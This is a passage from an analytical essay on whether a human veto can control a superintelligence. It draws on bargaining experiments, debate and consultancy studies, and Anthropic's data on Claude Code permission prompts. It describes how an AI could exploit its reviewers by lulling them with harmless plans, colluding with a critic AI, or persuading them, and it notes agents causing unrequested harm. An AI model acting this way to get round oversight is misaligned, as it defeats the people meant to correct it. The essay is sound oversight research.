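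The rules for resubmission might prevent some of this. Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth (2003), in *Bargaining under a deadline*, studied a game about dividing money in which a proposer whose offer is refused can try again, but only with an offer that is better for the other player. In theory the proposer ends up with almost nothing, because the other player can keep refusing while there is anything left to gain, but proposers in the experiments did better. The rule would also stop the leap from 2 to 10, because 10 is no better than 2 for someone who wants 6. Everyone can see which offer of money is better, but somebody would have to judge whether a new plan for the world was an improvement, and it would not be safe to leave that judgment to the machine.

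### Refusing at a cost

The humans in these models refuse a plan only if it is worse for them than the fallback, or if they expect something better later. Real people also refuse offers they consider unfair. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other, the responder, accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing, so a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

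*Evolution and the ultimatum game* (Schank and Miller, 2026) summarises several large reviews. Proposers offered 41.5 percent of the money on average, and the most common offer was half. Responders were willing to accept 27.1 percent on average, and they refused 16 percent of offers. Fewer than 4 percent of offers gave the responder a tenth or less.

Because people are willing to lose money, their threats to refuse are credible without any pledge. If the human in the hot city would rather stay hot than accept a plan that gave the AI nearly all the benefit, she might refuse anything above 4 degrees. An AI that knew this would propose 4 degrees instead of 6.

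Refusals also depend on the offers the proposer did not make, as Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) found in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*. Proposers chose between two ways to divide the money. One always gave 8 to the proposer and 2 to the responder, and the other varied. Güney and Newell (2013), in *Fairness overrides reputation*, repeated the experiment with 50 students as responders.

| The proposer's other option | Responders who refused 2 out of 10 |
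|---|---|
| 5 each | 60 percent |
| 2 for the proposer, 8 for the responder | 42 percent |
| 10 for the proposer, nothing for the responder | 18 percent |
| No other option | 14 percent |

The exact rates vary between studies. When the alternative was 10 and nothing, 9 percent refused in the original experiment and about 28 percent in another. In a second experiment, Güney and Newell made it impossible to blame the proposer for the choice, and the refusal rate in the first row fell to 37 percent. People seem to object both to getting less and to being treated badly on purpose.

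This gives a superintelligence another reason to withhold good plans, since people are more likely to refuse an unfair plan if they know a fairer one was possible.

These experiments are only a rough guide to vetoes. Cameron and McCarty warn that the ultimatum game leaves out situations that matter in veto bargaining, such as those in which the proposer's preferred option is already acceptable, and that it does not test what happens when the fallback changes. The evidence on whether stakes matter is mixed. Güney and Newell cite evidence that the usual pattern persists when the sums are large, but the encyclopedia article *Ultimatum game* cites work by Andersen and colleagues in which people refused fewer unfair offers as the sum grew. People who refuse a few dollars to punish an unfair stranger might therefore still accept an unfair proposal from a superintelligence if it included a cure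 for their child's illness.

### If the machine can predict the answer

In these models, a veto holder's bargaining strength comes from the proposer's uncertainty about what she will refuse, unless she can commit herself in advance or is willing to accept a loss to reject an unfair offer. This strength tends to decline over time. Cameron and McCarty describe a model in which a president vetoes bills early in his term to seem harder to please, and Congress makes larger concessions at first to discourage these vetoes. Later he has less reason to build a reputation, so the concessions shrink. Records of how often Congress supported presidents of the opposite party fit this prediction. A committee overseeing a superintelligence might likewise have the most influence when its members are new, and less after the machine has seen years of their answers.

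A superintelligence that could predict its judges perfectly would leave almost nothing to those who pretend to be stricter than they are. If it knew it was facing the person who wanted 5.5 degrees, it would ignore her threat and propose 10. But it would have to take seriously a judge who really would refuse, whether from anger at an unfair plan or because she had committed herself to refusing. Better prediction even helps such a judge, because the AI will not doubt her by mistake and leave both of them with the fallback.

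Designers could also keep the AI uncertain about whose approval it needed, however well it understood people, by choosing the judge by lot after it had submitted its plan. Suppose the possible judges wanted anything from 2 to 4 degrees of cooling, with every value equally likely. By the earlier calculation for an AI that did not know its judge's ideal, the AI would propose 4 degrees, although the most lenient judge would accept 8. This works only if the AI cannot predict the draw and cannot keep resubmitting a plan until it gets a lenient judge.

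Keeping votes secret would help for the same reason. Ali and colleagues show that their results also hold for a committee that decides by majority, provided the proposer learns only whether its proposal passed. Publishing the count might expose a machine that asked for too much, but it would also show the machine how much more it could ask for.

An AI that aims to please its judges might use the same predictions to give them what they want, depending on what it counts as pleasing them. If its goal is for the human to like the result as much as possible, it proposes the 3 degrees she wants, and better predictions make it more useful to her. If its goal is only for her to accept, it can propose any plan for up to 6 degrees, and an AI that can predict her answer with certainty has no reason to choose 3.

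Such an AI would serve her better if it were less certain how she would respond. People probably make fewer mistakes when a plan is much better than the fallback than when it is only slightly better. She would then be most likely to accept the plan she liked best, which would give the AI a reason to offer it. An AI that could also predict her mistakes would not have that reason.

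## Can people judge a plan made by a mind superior to theirs?

The human in the hot city always knew what she was voting on, because each plan was a number of degrees. A real plan from a superintelligence might change farming, medicine and the law at once, and her veto would be only as good as her understanding of what those changes would do. She could accept a bad plan or reject a good one, and guarding against one error tends to cause more of the other. If she rejected every plan she didn't fully understand, she would accept very few bad plans, but also very few good ones.

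### Whether checking is easier than creating

A judge less intelligent than the machine can still protect people if recognising a good plan is much easier than producing one. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of dangers hosted by his research institute, MIRI, Yudkowsky argued that it isn't, at least for the plans that matter most. People cannot examine every option a more intelligent machine considers. They also cannot foresee the consequences of the one it picks, because nobody fully understands the world in which it would be carried out.

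He compares this to showing an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century. Even if the builder gave them the complete and correct design, they could not work out why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics they don't know.

Yudkowsky was mainly concerned with plans powerful enough to protect the world from other dangerous AIs. If people could not have come up with such a plan themselves, it must draw on knowledge they lack, so they cannot predict everything it would do. A machine whose every effect they could predict would have to be much weaker than they are in that field. He pointed out that nobody could predict everything even an equally clever human would do when trying to fool them.

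Paul Christiano answered the same year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thought Yudkowsky's claim was probably wrong and clearly overconfident, because in almost every field of research and development, checking is "much, much easier than generation". When a reader asked for examples, he said that testing whether a quantum computer works is easier than building one, and that a mediocre computer scientist can recognise an important idea she would never have had. He also doubted that an AI's knowledge would be as alien as Yudkowsky expected, since much of its science might come from explicit reasoning and experiment that human scientists would recognise.

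In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, says his best guess is that his views differ from Christiano's because they disagree about how easy checking is. The usual argument on Wentworth's side is that the hard part of checking is often knowing what to ask, which takes the same expertise as doing the work. Someone who can't program can see whether an app opens, but won't think to ask whether another programmer could safely change it next year.

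Experts miss things too, even when nobody is trying to deceive them. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries match. Mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before one of them found a gap in it.

Christiano's examples are mostly of finished things that people can try out. A veto holder has to decide before the plan takes effect, based only on a description. Her question is also harder, because she has to rule out every way the plan could do something terrible, whereas one successful demonstration can show that a computer works. If the machine doesn't mention a danger, she has to think of it herself, which is closer to creating than to checking. She would be in a better position if the machine worked in stages, as Bostrom's genies could, because she would see some results before approving the rest.

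Christiano was also thinking largely of AIs that would speed up research before they became catastrophically dangerous. He agreed that AI would eventually be wildly superhuman and that people would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control over extremely powerful systems with the wrong goals. His argument gives good reason to expect useful human review of early AIs' work, but much weaker reason to trust a committee's review of a superintelligence's plan for the world.

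### What the machine doesn't know to mention

The AI might make its plan easier to judge by showing the reviewer the parts she would dislike, as the oracle does in Bostrom's preview. Grace doubted that this would work. People want a review partly because they may have failed to give the AI all of their values, and an AI that lacks a value is unlikely to recognize which parts of its plan violate it. The preview would help only in a fairly narrow range of cases, where the AI did not know some details of what people value but could still identify the parts of the plan those gaps affect.

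Suppose a machine has never learned that people sometimes want to be alone. It designs a city where everyone is healthy, safe and never alone. Its summary of the plan covers health, crime and income. If the person judging the plan asks whether it contains anything she would hate, the machine honestly answers no.

Bostrom's idea of including the biographies of a few randomly chosen people is a partial remedy, because the machine can pick people at random without knowing what matters. The judge might notice, for example, that nobody in these biographies is ever alone. This works best for harms that affect nearly everyone. If a plan ruined the life of one person in a thousand, twenty random biographies would have only about a 2 percent chance of including a victim. Somebody also has to choose the details in each biography, and a machine that thought solitude was unimportant might leave it out.

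### Good futures that look horrifying

A judge who sees everything may still reject a good plan. Yudkowsky asked whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagined Americans from 1800 looking at America in 2000. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended. Others would be appalled that federal law had decided for every state whether black people were people. Even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might doubt that abolition was a good idea if it led to that.

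He thought something about humanity's distant future was guaranteed to horrify people today, however good that future was, because part of what makes it better will be moral change they have not been through. A truly terrible future would horrify them as well, so their horror is weaker evidence that a future is bad than it seems. Suppose half of the futures a machine might propose are bad, and a judge rejects 90 percent of the bad ones and 60 percent of the good ones. When she rejects a future, the chance that it is bad rises only from 50 to 60 percent. Her approval is stronger evidence, because it lowers that chance from 50 to 20 percent.

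This is why Yudkowsky wanted his Last Judge to be tolerant and broad-minded. But a judge who has learned to distrust her own disgust will also accept some futures that really are disgusting. In one of his hard cases, a machine might give every infant exactly what that infant would want for itself, so infants never grow into ordinary human adults. The Last Judge would see weeping parents, read wise philosophical justifications, and have to decide whether to shut the machine down. Yudkowsky did not expect this future, but he admitted that if he wrote down ten questions of this kind, he would not get ten correct answers.

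The 1800 example also depends on who is judging. An enslaved person in 1800 would probably have readily approved of abolition, but would not have been allowed on the committee. A small group of similar people with a veto will tend to reject any improvements they find threatening.

Reviewing plans one at a time makes this error less likely, because Americans in 1990 would have found the America of 2000 much less shocking than Americans in 1800 would have. But it also makes the opposite error more likely, because people who get used to each change before judging the next could approve a series of changes that leads to a future they would have refused at the start.

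### What a judge gains by asking questions

Computer scientists have studied how much a weak judge can learn from a much more powerful but untrusted party, called the prover. The judge is a computer that has to work quickly, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square.

If the prover hands over one fixed, written proof, the judge can settle the problems in a class called NP. These are yes-or-no problems in which every yes has a proof that can be checked quickly. One example is whether any route through a thousand cities is shorter than 20,000 kilometres. Finding such a route may be extremely hard, but anyone who has one can check it by adding up the distances.

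PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, with no limit on time. It includes all of NP and, most researchers believe, much harder problems too. A typical one is whether the first player can force a win in a complicated game with a limited number of moves. The obvious written proof would list a reply to everything the opponent might do. If the opponent has ten options on each of fifty turns, the list covers 10⁵⁰ cases, which is too many for any judge to read.

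In 1990, building on the work of several others, Adi Shamir proved that a quick judge can settle every problem in PSPACE if she may question the prover and choose her questions at random. A simple example shows why randomness helps. A colour-blind judge holds two balls that look identical to her, and the prover says that one is red and the other green. She puts them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. If the balls differ in colour, the prover always answers correctly. If they are the same, it can only guess, and its chance of guessing correctly twenty times in a row is less than one in a million. The judge can therefore check a difference she cannot see, even if the prover is a superintelligence that can predict her every habit, because it cannot predict the coin.

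In Shamir's method, the prover's claim becomes a statement about polynomials, which are expressions such as x² + 3x. The judge tests it at a number she picks at random. Two different polynomials of degree 10 agree at ten numbers at most, so if she picks from a billion numbers, a false polynomial has at most ten chances in a billion of matching the true one. A lying prover therefore almost always has to lie again at the next step to cover the first lie, and so on until the claim is simple enough for the judge to check herself.

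A second AI can also help a person judge an answer. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed a method called debate, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. They showed that if both AIs play perfectly, a quick judge can again settle any problem in PSPACE. In the game example, she can have the two AIs play one game and see who wins, instead of considering all 10⁵⁰ cases.

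These theorems suggest that a judge gains a lot from asking questions, and a bare veto gives its holder no right to have any answered. But the theorems apply only to precisely defined problems, where the judge can settle the last step correctly by herself. Nobody has a formula for whether a plan is good for people, so a judge might follow every earlier step perfectly and still be unable to judge the last one. The theorems also assume that the judge makes no mistakes and that nothing the prover tells her can change how she reasons, but people do make mistakes, and what they are told can change how they reason.

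### How persuasive machines already are

Experiments give some idea of how easily a machine can change people's minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on 6,923 people that compared AI models with human persuaders. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI or a human, and rated it again. The best human persuaders were competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, were paid for about eight hours of research each, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

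The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat about something unrelated, and the AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. A judge who is inclined to refuse is more like the people who started out opposed. Of those people, 48 percent ended up in favour after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to human persuaders, depending on the group.

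The AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted very well how far people's views moved, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also largely unable to spot falsehoods. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was only 0.05, where 0 means no relationship.

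Policy opinions have no official right answer, so these experiments measured how far people's opinions moved, not whether they ended up wrong. Among the participants who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a committee could approve an irreversible plan before the effect faded.

Designers could limit how much a superintelligence may write in support of its plan, and how fast. This would probably make the judges less likely to accept the plan uncritically. But a shorter case leaves more out, and the superintelligence may omit most of what the judges need to know.

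### One adviser or two

Other experiments use questions with known answers, so they can show whether people's judgement gets better or worse. They usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one AI argues for an answer that may be right or wrong. Consultancy is closer than debate to a bare veto, where the only expert is the AI that wrote the plan.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. They could question the AIs advising them over three rounds. The share of correct judgements rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent when two AIs argued opposite sides, but fell slightly, from 61.4 to 60.0 percent, when a single AI gave advice.

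That small drop hides two large effects. The single adviser was arguing for the truth in about half of the sessions. Combining the figures that Rahman and colleagues give for each type of session shows what happened:

| What the single adviser argued for | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| The true answer | 62 percent | 84 percent |
| The false answer | 61 percent | 37 percent |

People judged much better with a truthful adviser, but did worse than a coin toss with an untruthful one. Only about half of those who started with the right answer kept it after an adviser argued against it. The advisers were GPT-4o, which is far weaker than a superintelligence. So if people can rely on a superintelligence to describe its plan truthfully, its explanations may be the best help they could get in judging the plan. If they can't, they might do better to ignore what it says.

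Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used stronger AIs and less familiar subjects, such as "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the usual molecules. Across five experiments, 507 people chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading what the AIs said. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. With a single adviser, accuracy changed little, from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

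The people in the debate group started worse than chance, so they had more room to improve, and they finished about 9 points ahead of those with a single adviser. They still chose the false statement 42 percent of the time. Combining several people's answers in a weighted vote raised accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 percent in the study by Carro and colleagues, which is a point in favour of giving a veto to a committee.

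Debate works because a judge who would never find a flaw herself may recognise it once someone points it out. Christiano similarly thought it would be much easier to recognise a good argument against computer hardware that only looked useful than to design such hardware. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which AI-written criticism helped people find mistakes in summaries and code, although the AI critics also reported problems that did not exist. False alarms like these would push a judge towards rejecting good plans.

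This help may be limited. The same review cites research on four oversight games, including debate. In all four, the overseer succeeded less often as the system under supervision grew stronger. The critic might also collude with the system it is checking. Yudkowsky warned in MIRI's list that two superintelligences with different goals might cooperate against the humans who had set them to argue. A machine that designed something dangerous could promise half the universe to the machine checking the design in return for approving it.

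### When the judges are experts

Most of the people in these experiments were members of the public, but a real veto would presumably go to specialists. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) examined how well specialists judge proposals in their own field. An AI model wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each set, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs.

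Before the discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only an estimated 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Sometimes they disagreed about whether a technique would work, and sometimes someone had misread the proposal. When Baig and colleagues counted only judgements that the researchers made after discussion and felt strongly confident in, agreement rose to 68 percent. It rose to 77 percent when they also excluded pairs whose scores were less than two points apart, leaving 92 pairs.

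The best AI model they tested chose the researchers' preferred proposal in 60 percent of those pairs, and several other leading models did little better than chance. An AI assistant might therefore give a committee only limited help with the kind of judgement that people find hardest. But nobody carried out the proposals, so the researchers may have agreed on the worse one, and a model that disagreed with them may sometimes have been right.

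Choosing the better of two proposals also requires finer judgement than a veto usually does. A committee that could not reliably rank two decent plans might still recognise a disastrous one. The low initial agreement is more worrying for plans near the border between acceptable and unacceptable, where the decision would depend heavily on which experts were on the committee. Discussion seems to be an easy way to improve these judgements, at least when it helps someone notice that they have misread the plan.

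### An idealised judge who doesn't refuse

If human judges are too easily fooled or shocked, designers could give the veto to an idealised judge, such as a computed version of a person that knows more and reasons better than the real person. Thomas Cederborg argues in *The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI* that even this judge might fail to refuse a terrible plan.

In his example, a team wants to extrapolate a man called Steve and give the result a veto over the launch of an AI. Their method is based on a mistaken idea of what a human mind is, so it starts from something that depends on the details of Steve's brain but isn't really Steve. The resulting judge is extremely intelligent and understands exactly what has gone wrong. It dislikes the AI's goal but lets the launch go ahead, because it knows it doesn't come from a human and feels very uncomfortable about interfering with anything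 humans have started. Steve doesn't object because he never saw the flaw, and neither does the AI, since the flawed goal is its own.

One safeguard is to require the idealised judge to approve of the method that produced it, but Cederborg thinks this could make things worse. Suppose the method is meant to produce an idealised version of a man called Steve, and one possible result is Dave, who approves of any method that produces Dave. The safeguard favours judges like Dave, even if the real Steve would have been appalled to have Dave speak for him. It may also reject the judges people most need. If the AI's goal and the judge's design share a hidden mistake, a judge who understood the mistake would disapprove of its own design and fail the test, while a judge who didn't would pass.

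The story about Steve is far-fetched, and Cederborg offers it as one of many ways such a judge could go wrong. The shared mistake is the more serious possibility. A team that got the goal wrong is likely to make related errors when it designs the judge, and a second check adds much less safety if it misses the same errors as the first. Human committees have the same weakness if their members were trained by the people who built the machine.

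Cederborg's comparison with a seatbelt applies here, because a team that trusts its judge may launch an AI that it would otherwise have held back. Suppose a team will accept a 5 percent risk of disaster, and its AI's goal has a 20 percent chance of being disastrous. Without a judge, the team doesn't launch. It then adds a judge that it expects to catch nine disasters in ten, which would lower the risk to 2 percent, so it launches. If the judge catches only half of them, the actual risk is 10 percent. That is half the risk of launching without a judge, but the team wouldn't have launched without one. If the team had planned to launch anyway, perhaps because a rival was close behind, the same judge would have cut the risk from 20 percent to 10.

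## What do people do when their only power over a machine is to approve or refuse?

A committee that could judge a superintelligence's plans might still approve them without reading them. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. A board of directors has formal authority over a company's managers, but if it approves whatever they suggest, the managers have the real authority.

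### When the right to decide becomes empty

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate recommends a project to his boss, who may study the options herself. If she learns what each project is worth, she picks the one she likes best. If she doesn't, she approves his recommendation, because his choice is good for her on average and a project she picked blindly might be terrible. He then has real authority, although she could overrule him.

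Suppose the subordinate is a machine that always knows what every project is worth. Leaving aside the cost of studying the options, the boss can expect to gain

E × B + (1 − E) × α × B

where B is the value to her of her favourite project, E is the chance that she understands the options, and α is the share of B that she gets on average from the machine's favourite. If B is 100, α is 0.4 and she understands the options a quarter of the time, she gets 55. If she understands them one time in a hundred, she gets 40.6, which is practically the 40 she would get if the machine decided alone. Her formal authority is then almost empty. This happens when she rarely knows enough to choose and the recommendations she hasn't checked are still better on average than doing nothing. If they were worse than nothing, she would do better to refuse them all.

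This boss has more than a bare veto, since she can replace the machine's project with her own. Knowledge would help her less if she could only accept or reject. If every proposal were at least slightly better for her than nothing, she would accept them all and get 40 however much she knew. Knowing more would help only if some proposals were harmful. Suppose 70 percent of them are worth 100 to her and the other 30 percent leave her 100 worse off. She gets 40 on average by approving everything, 70 if she understands every proposal, and 47.5 if she understands one in four.

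Rubber-stamping can therefore be a sensible response to ignorance, but some arrangements make the ignorance worse. Aghion and Tirole list overwork, urgent decisions and having several bosses, each of whom gets only part of the benefit of looking into a project. For the same reason, giving a veto to a committee makes the verdict more accurate by combining several people's judgements, but leaves each member with less reason to read the plan. Aghion and Tirole also note that outside examiners who first get involved when they receive a thesis usually have to accept it.

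### Permission prompts

Millions of people now use AI agents that give them something close to a bare veto. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs programs on a user's computer. Until Anthropic began to change the default in August 2026, it normally asked the user to allow or refuse before it ran a command or changed a file.

Claude Code users nearly always approved its requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93 percent and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a rate of 97 percent.

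Claude Code users rejected 39 percent of the plans it showed them for approval, a much higher rate than for single commands, so an answer about a plan carried about five times as much information as an answer about a command. Plans come up less often than commands, and a mistake in a plan affects more of the work. A user who rejects a plan can also explain what she wants changed, which gives her more reason to reject it than a veto holder would have. The higher rejection rate is still somewhat encouraging, because the people overseeing a superintelligence would presumably review plans rather than commands.

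To find out how well people check commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Only 143 refused the command. Anthropic also gave the same commands to an automatic check, in which another AI model decides whether to block an action.

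| Who blocked the dangerous command | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and the automatic check | 137 |
| Only the automatic check | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the commands, and the automatic check caught 89 percent. Using both would have raised the share caught to only 89.6 percent.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing human approval with the automatic check, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they weren't working on their own projects. But neither fact easily explains why the testers became less attentive during a session. They caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

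### Careless approval and correct approval

A high approval rate doesn't show that the reviewer is careless. If 97 percent of an agent's commands are safe and useful, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 percent of the agent's commands. A reviewer who refuses three commands in every hundred at random will have the same approval rate. Telling the two apart requires knowing which commands were bad.

Planting a bad request is the most direct way to find out whether people judge requests before approving them. The testers approved 86 percent of dangerous commands, and the soundness of the requests can't explain that. Another method is to compare how people respond to naturally occurring good and bad advice, provided that someone can later work out which was which. Records of reading time are less useful. They can show that a committee approved a fifty-page plan too quickly to have read it, but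 not whether a committee that spent a week on it understood it.

The testers' results also suggest that careless review leaves an approved request only slightly less likely to be dangerous. Suppose one request in a hundred is dangerous, and a reviewer catches 13.6 percent of the dangerous ones while approving 97 percent of all requests. About 0.89 percent of the requests she approves will be dangerous, compared with 1 percent without review.

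Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, on the scale of deleting data from a live database, appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with human approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automatic check. This is weaker evidence than the planted commands, because users chose the mode themselves and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work.

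The automatic check can't fully replace a careful person. In earlier tests, it approved 17 percent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what its user wanted, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. The checking model receives the user's messages and Claude's commands, but the engineers withheld Claude's explanations so that Claude could not persuade it to approve something. In Anthropic's tests, the checking model did worse when it also received what Claude had written and what its tools had returned. Someone reviewing a superintelligence's plan for the oceans couldn't easily copy this design, because she would have little to judge except the machine's description.

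### From approving to interrupting

Many users give up the veto when they can. By the summer of 2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission prompts switched off. About half of active command-line users had written rules that approved some commands in advance, and these rules were often so broad that they allowed almost anything.

People become more willing to let an agent approve its own actions as they gain experience with it. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it approve all its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions. Among those who had used it about 750 times, the share was over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops), compared with 5 percent for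 beginners. Anthropic concluded that experienced users had moved from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when something went wrong.

The Decoder, a technology news site, said that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Some of the increase may also have nothing to do with vigilance, because a beginner who dislikes a command can refuse it at the prompt, while someone who has switched off the prompts has to interrupt it.

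Claude itself sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5 percent when the user changed the requirements. So people who could choose how to supervise an agent often gave up approving each step and interrupted to direct it instead.

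People also supervised agents less on harder tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, humans were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. On the hardest tasks in Claude Code, the agent stopped to ask its user a question more often than the user interrupted it. This is useful when the agent correctly identifies what it is unsure about, but the agent's judgement then determines much of what its user gets to consider.

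### Officials who can overrule an algorithm

Officials, like programmers at a prompt, may approve nearly everything a program decides, even when the decisions affect other people's lives. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. According to HIIG's *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from a German institute that studies the internet and society, the program scored facts such as a person's age, disability and main obstacle to finding work. A third of people got the profile that offered the least help. Clerks were supposed to make the final decision, but they changed fewer than one profile in a hundred.

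In an official evaluation cited in GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019), 44 percent of job centre staff said the program was useless in their everyday work. *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) found that staff were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to override it, partly because of government policy and the way the job centres were run.

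The small number of overrides did not show that the profiles were sound, either. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, concluded that the data were unreliable and that the designers had fitted the formula to their existing assumptions.

The override rate understates the clerks' influence. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that some quietly worked around the program without openly correcting it, and GISWatch reports that some adjusted a profile to suit the person in front of them. Clerks also conducted the interview and entered the answers, so they had some control over what the program produced. People who could only accept or reject a superintelligence's plans would not have these ways of influencing the outcome. Polish activists eventually persuaded the country's human rights commissioner to take the matter to the Constitutional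 Court, which ruled against the scheme in 2018, and the government abandoned it the next year.

Prison staff in Catalonia can likewise change the risk level that a program called RisCanvi gives to a prisoner, and they have disagreed with it in about 3.2 percent of cases. This figure alone doesn't show whether they were careless, because agreeing 96.8 percent of the time would be right only if the program were that accurate.

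A child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, offers better evidence. When someone reports that a child may be in danger, call workers decide whether to investigate, with the help of a computer-generated risk score. For a time, a software fault made some of the scores wrong, which created a natural test of the workers' judgment. In most of these cases, the workers overrode the program when they should have, and they avoided dismissing reports when the score understated the risk. Their decisions also produced smaller racial disparities than the algorithm alone would have, because they relied on more than the score.

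These workers had a great advantage over someone reviewing a superintelligence's plan. They had details from the report that the score did not reflect, and they knew the signs that a child is in danger. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, they were informed, so they had real as well as formal authority. They could also order an investigation that the program advised against, which a bare veto would not allow.

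### Green's objection to human oversight

The public policy scholar Ben Green thinks governments rely far too much on people to oversee algorithms. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies and finds that most people can't do the oversight the policies require. It also finds that they make it easier for governments to adopt bad algorithms, because having a human reviewer is reassuring and lets agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm. In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), he adds that overseers "have many cases to review" and little time.

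He proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its overseers could catch mistakes. The public would then review the case before the agency could go ahead.

The Allegheny workers are the natural counterexample to Green's first charge, and he discusses them in his article. They show that people can catch a machine's errors, at least when they have information of their own. But they don't refute his proposal, because a hotline that could show such results would pass his test. A job centre whose clerks almost never changed a profile would have more trouble passing it.

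His second charge depends on what would happen without the overseer, as with an unreliable judge who decides whether an AI is launched. A reviewer who catches one error in eight does some good if the agency would have used the algorithm anyway, but may do harm if the agency adopted it only because she was there. Governments seem to be moving further toward the reliance on human review that Green dislikes. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard in American rules for government AI.

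### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants or assess people for credit. Their makers must design them so that overseers can understand what the systems can and can't do, notice malfunctions, interpret the output correctly and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Overseers must also be able to ignore, override or reverse the output, decide not to use the system, or halt it safely with a stop button or something similar.

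These are mainly powers to block. A recruiter who overrides a program's ranking can also direct the outcome by hiring someone else. She has that power because hiring is her job and the program only advises her.

Article 14 mostly works like a right of objection, since it doesn't require anyone to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd, where normally nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Article 14 doesn't specifically require tests of how often overseers catch mistakes, which is the evidence Green would want first.

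The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has agreed to postpone them until December 2, 2027, and until August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws.

### From coding agents to a superintelligence

The decline in the testers' attention has more to do with people than with the machine, so there is no reason to expect a more capable machine to fix it. A more reliable one could make it worse. A user who answers a hundred prompts a day will see a dangerous request about once a day if one in a hundred is dangerous. If the rate is one in a million, she will see one about every 27 years and will have had no practice at recognizing it.

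The rates would probably be different for people vetoing a superintelligence's plans. A committee that received one plan a month and had a staff to study it should do much better than a tester on her sixtieth prompt. But Anthropic's planted commands were clearly dangerous, so the experiment mainly measured whether people were paying attention. A superintelligence's harmful plan might look safe even to a committee that read every word.

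The errors in Poland and Allegheny were also unintentional. A superintelligence with bad aims could learn which mistakes its reviewers miss, and could submit harmless plans for years until they relax. The fall from 17 to 5 percent suggests that waiting would work.

Designers could try to keep a committee alert by regularly slipping in plans they knew to be bad, much as some airports add images of fake weapons to luggage scans. They could also measure the share of these plans the committee caught, which is far more informative than its approval rate. But people can only write test plans with harms they can think of. A committee that caught every one would have shown that it was reading carefully, and might still miss a plan that was harmful in a way nobody had imagined.

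## Would a right to amend, or a smaller addition, serve better?

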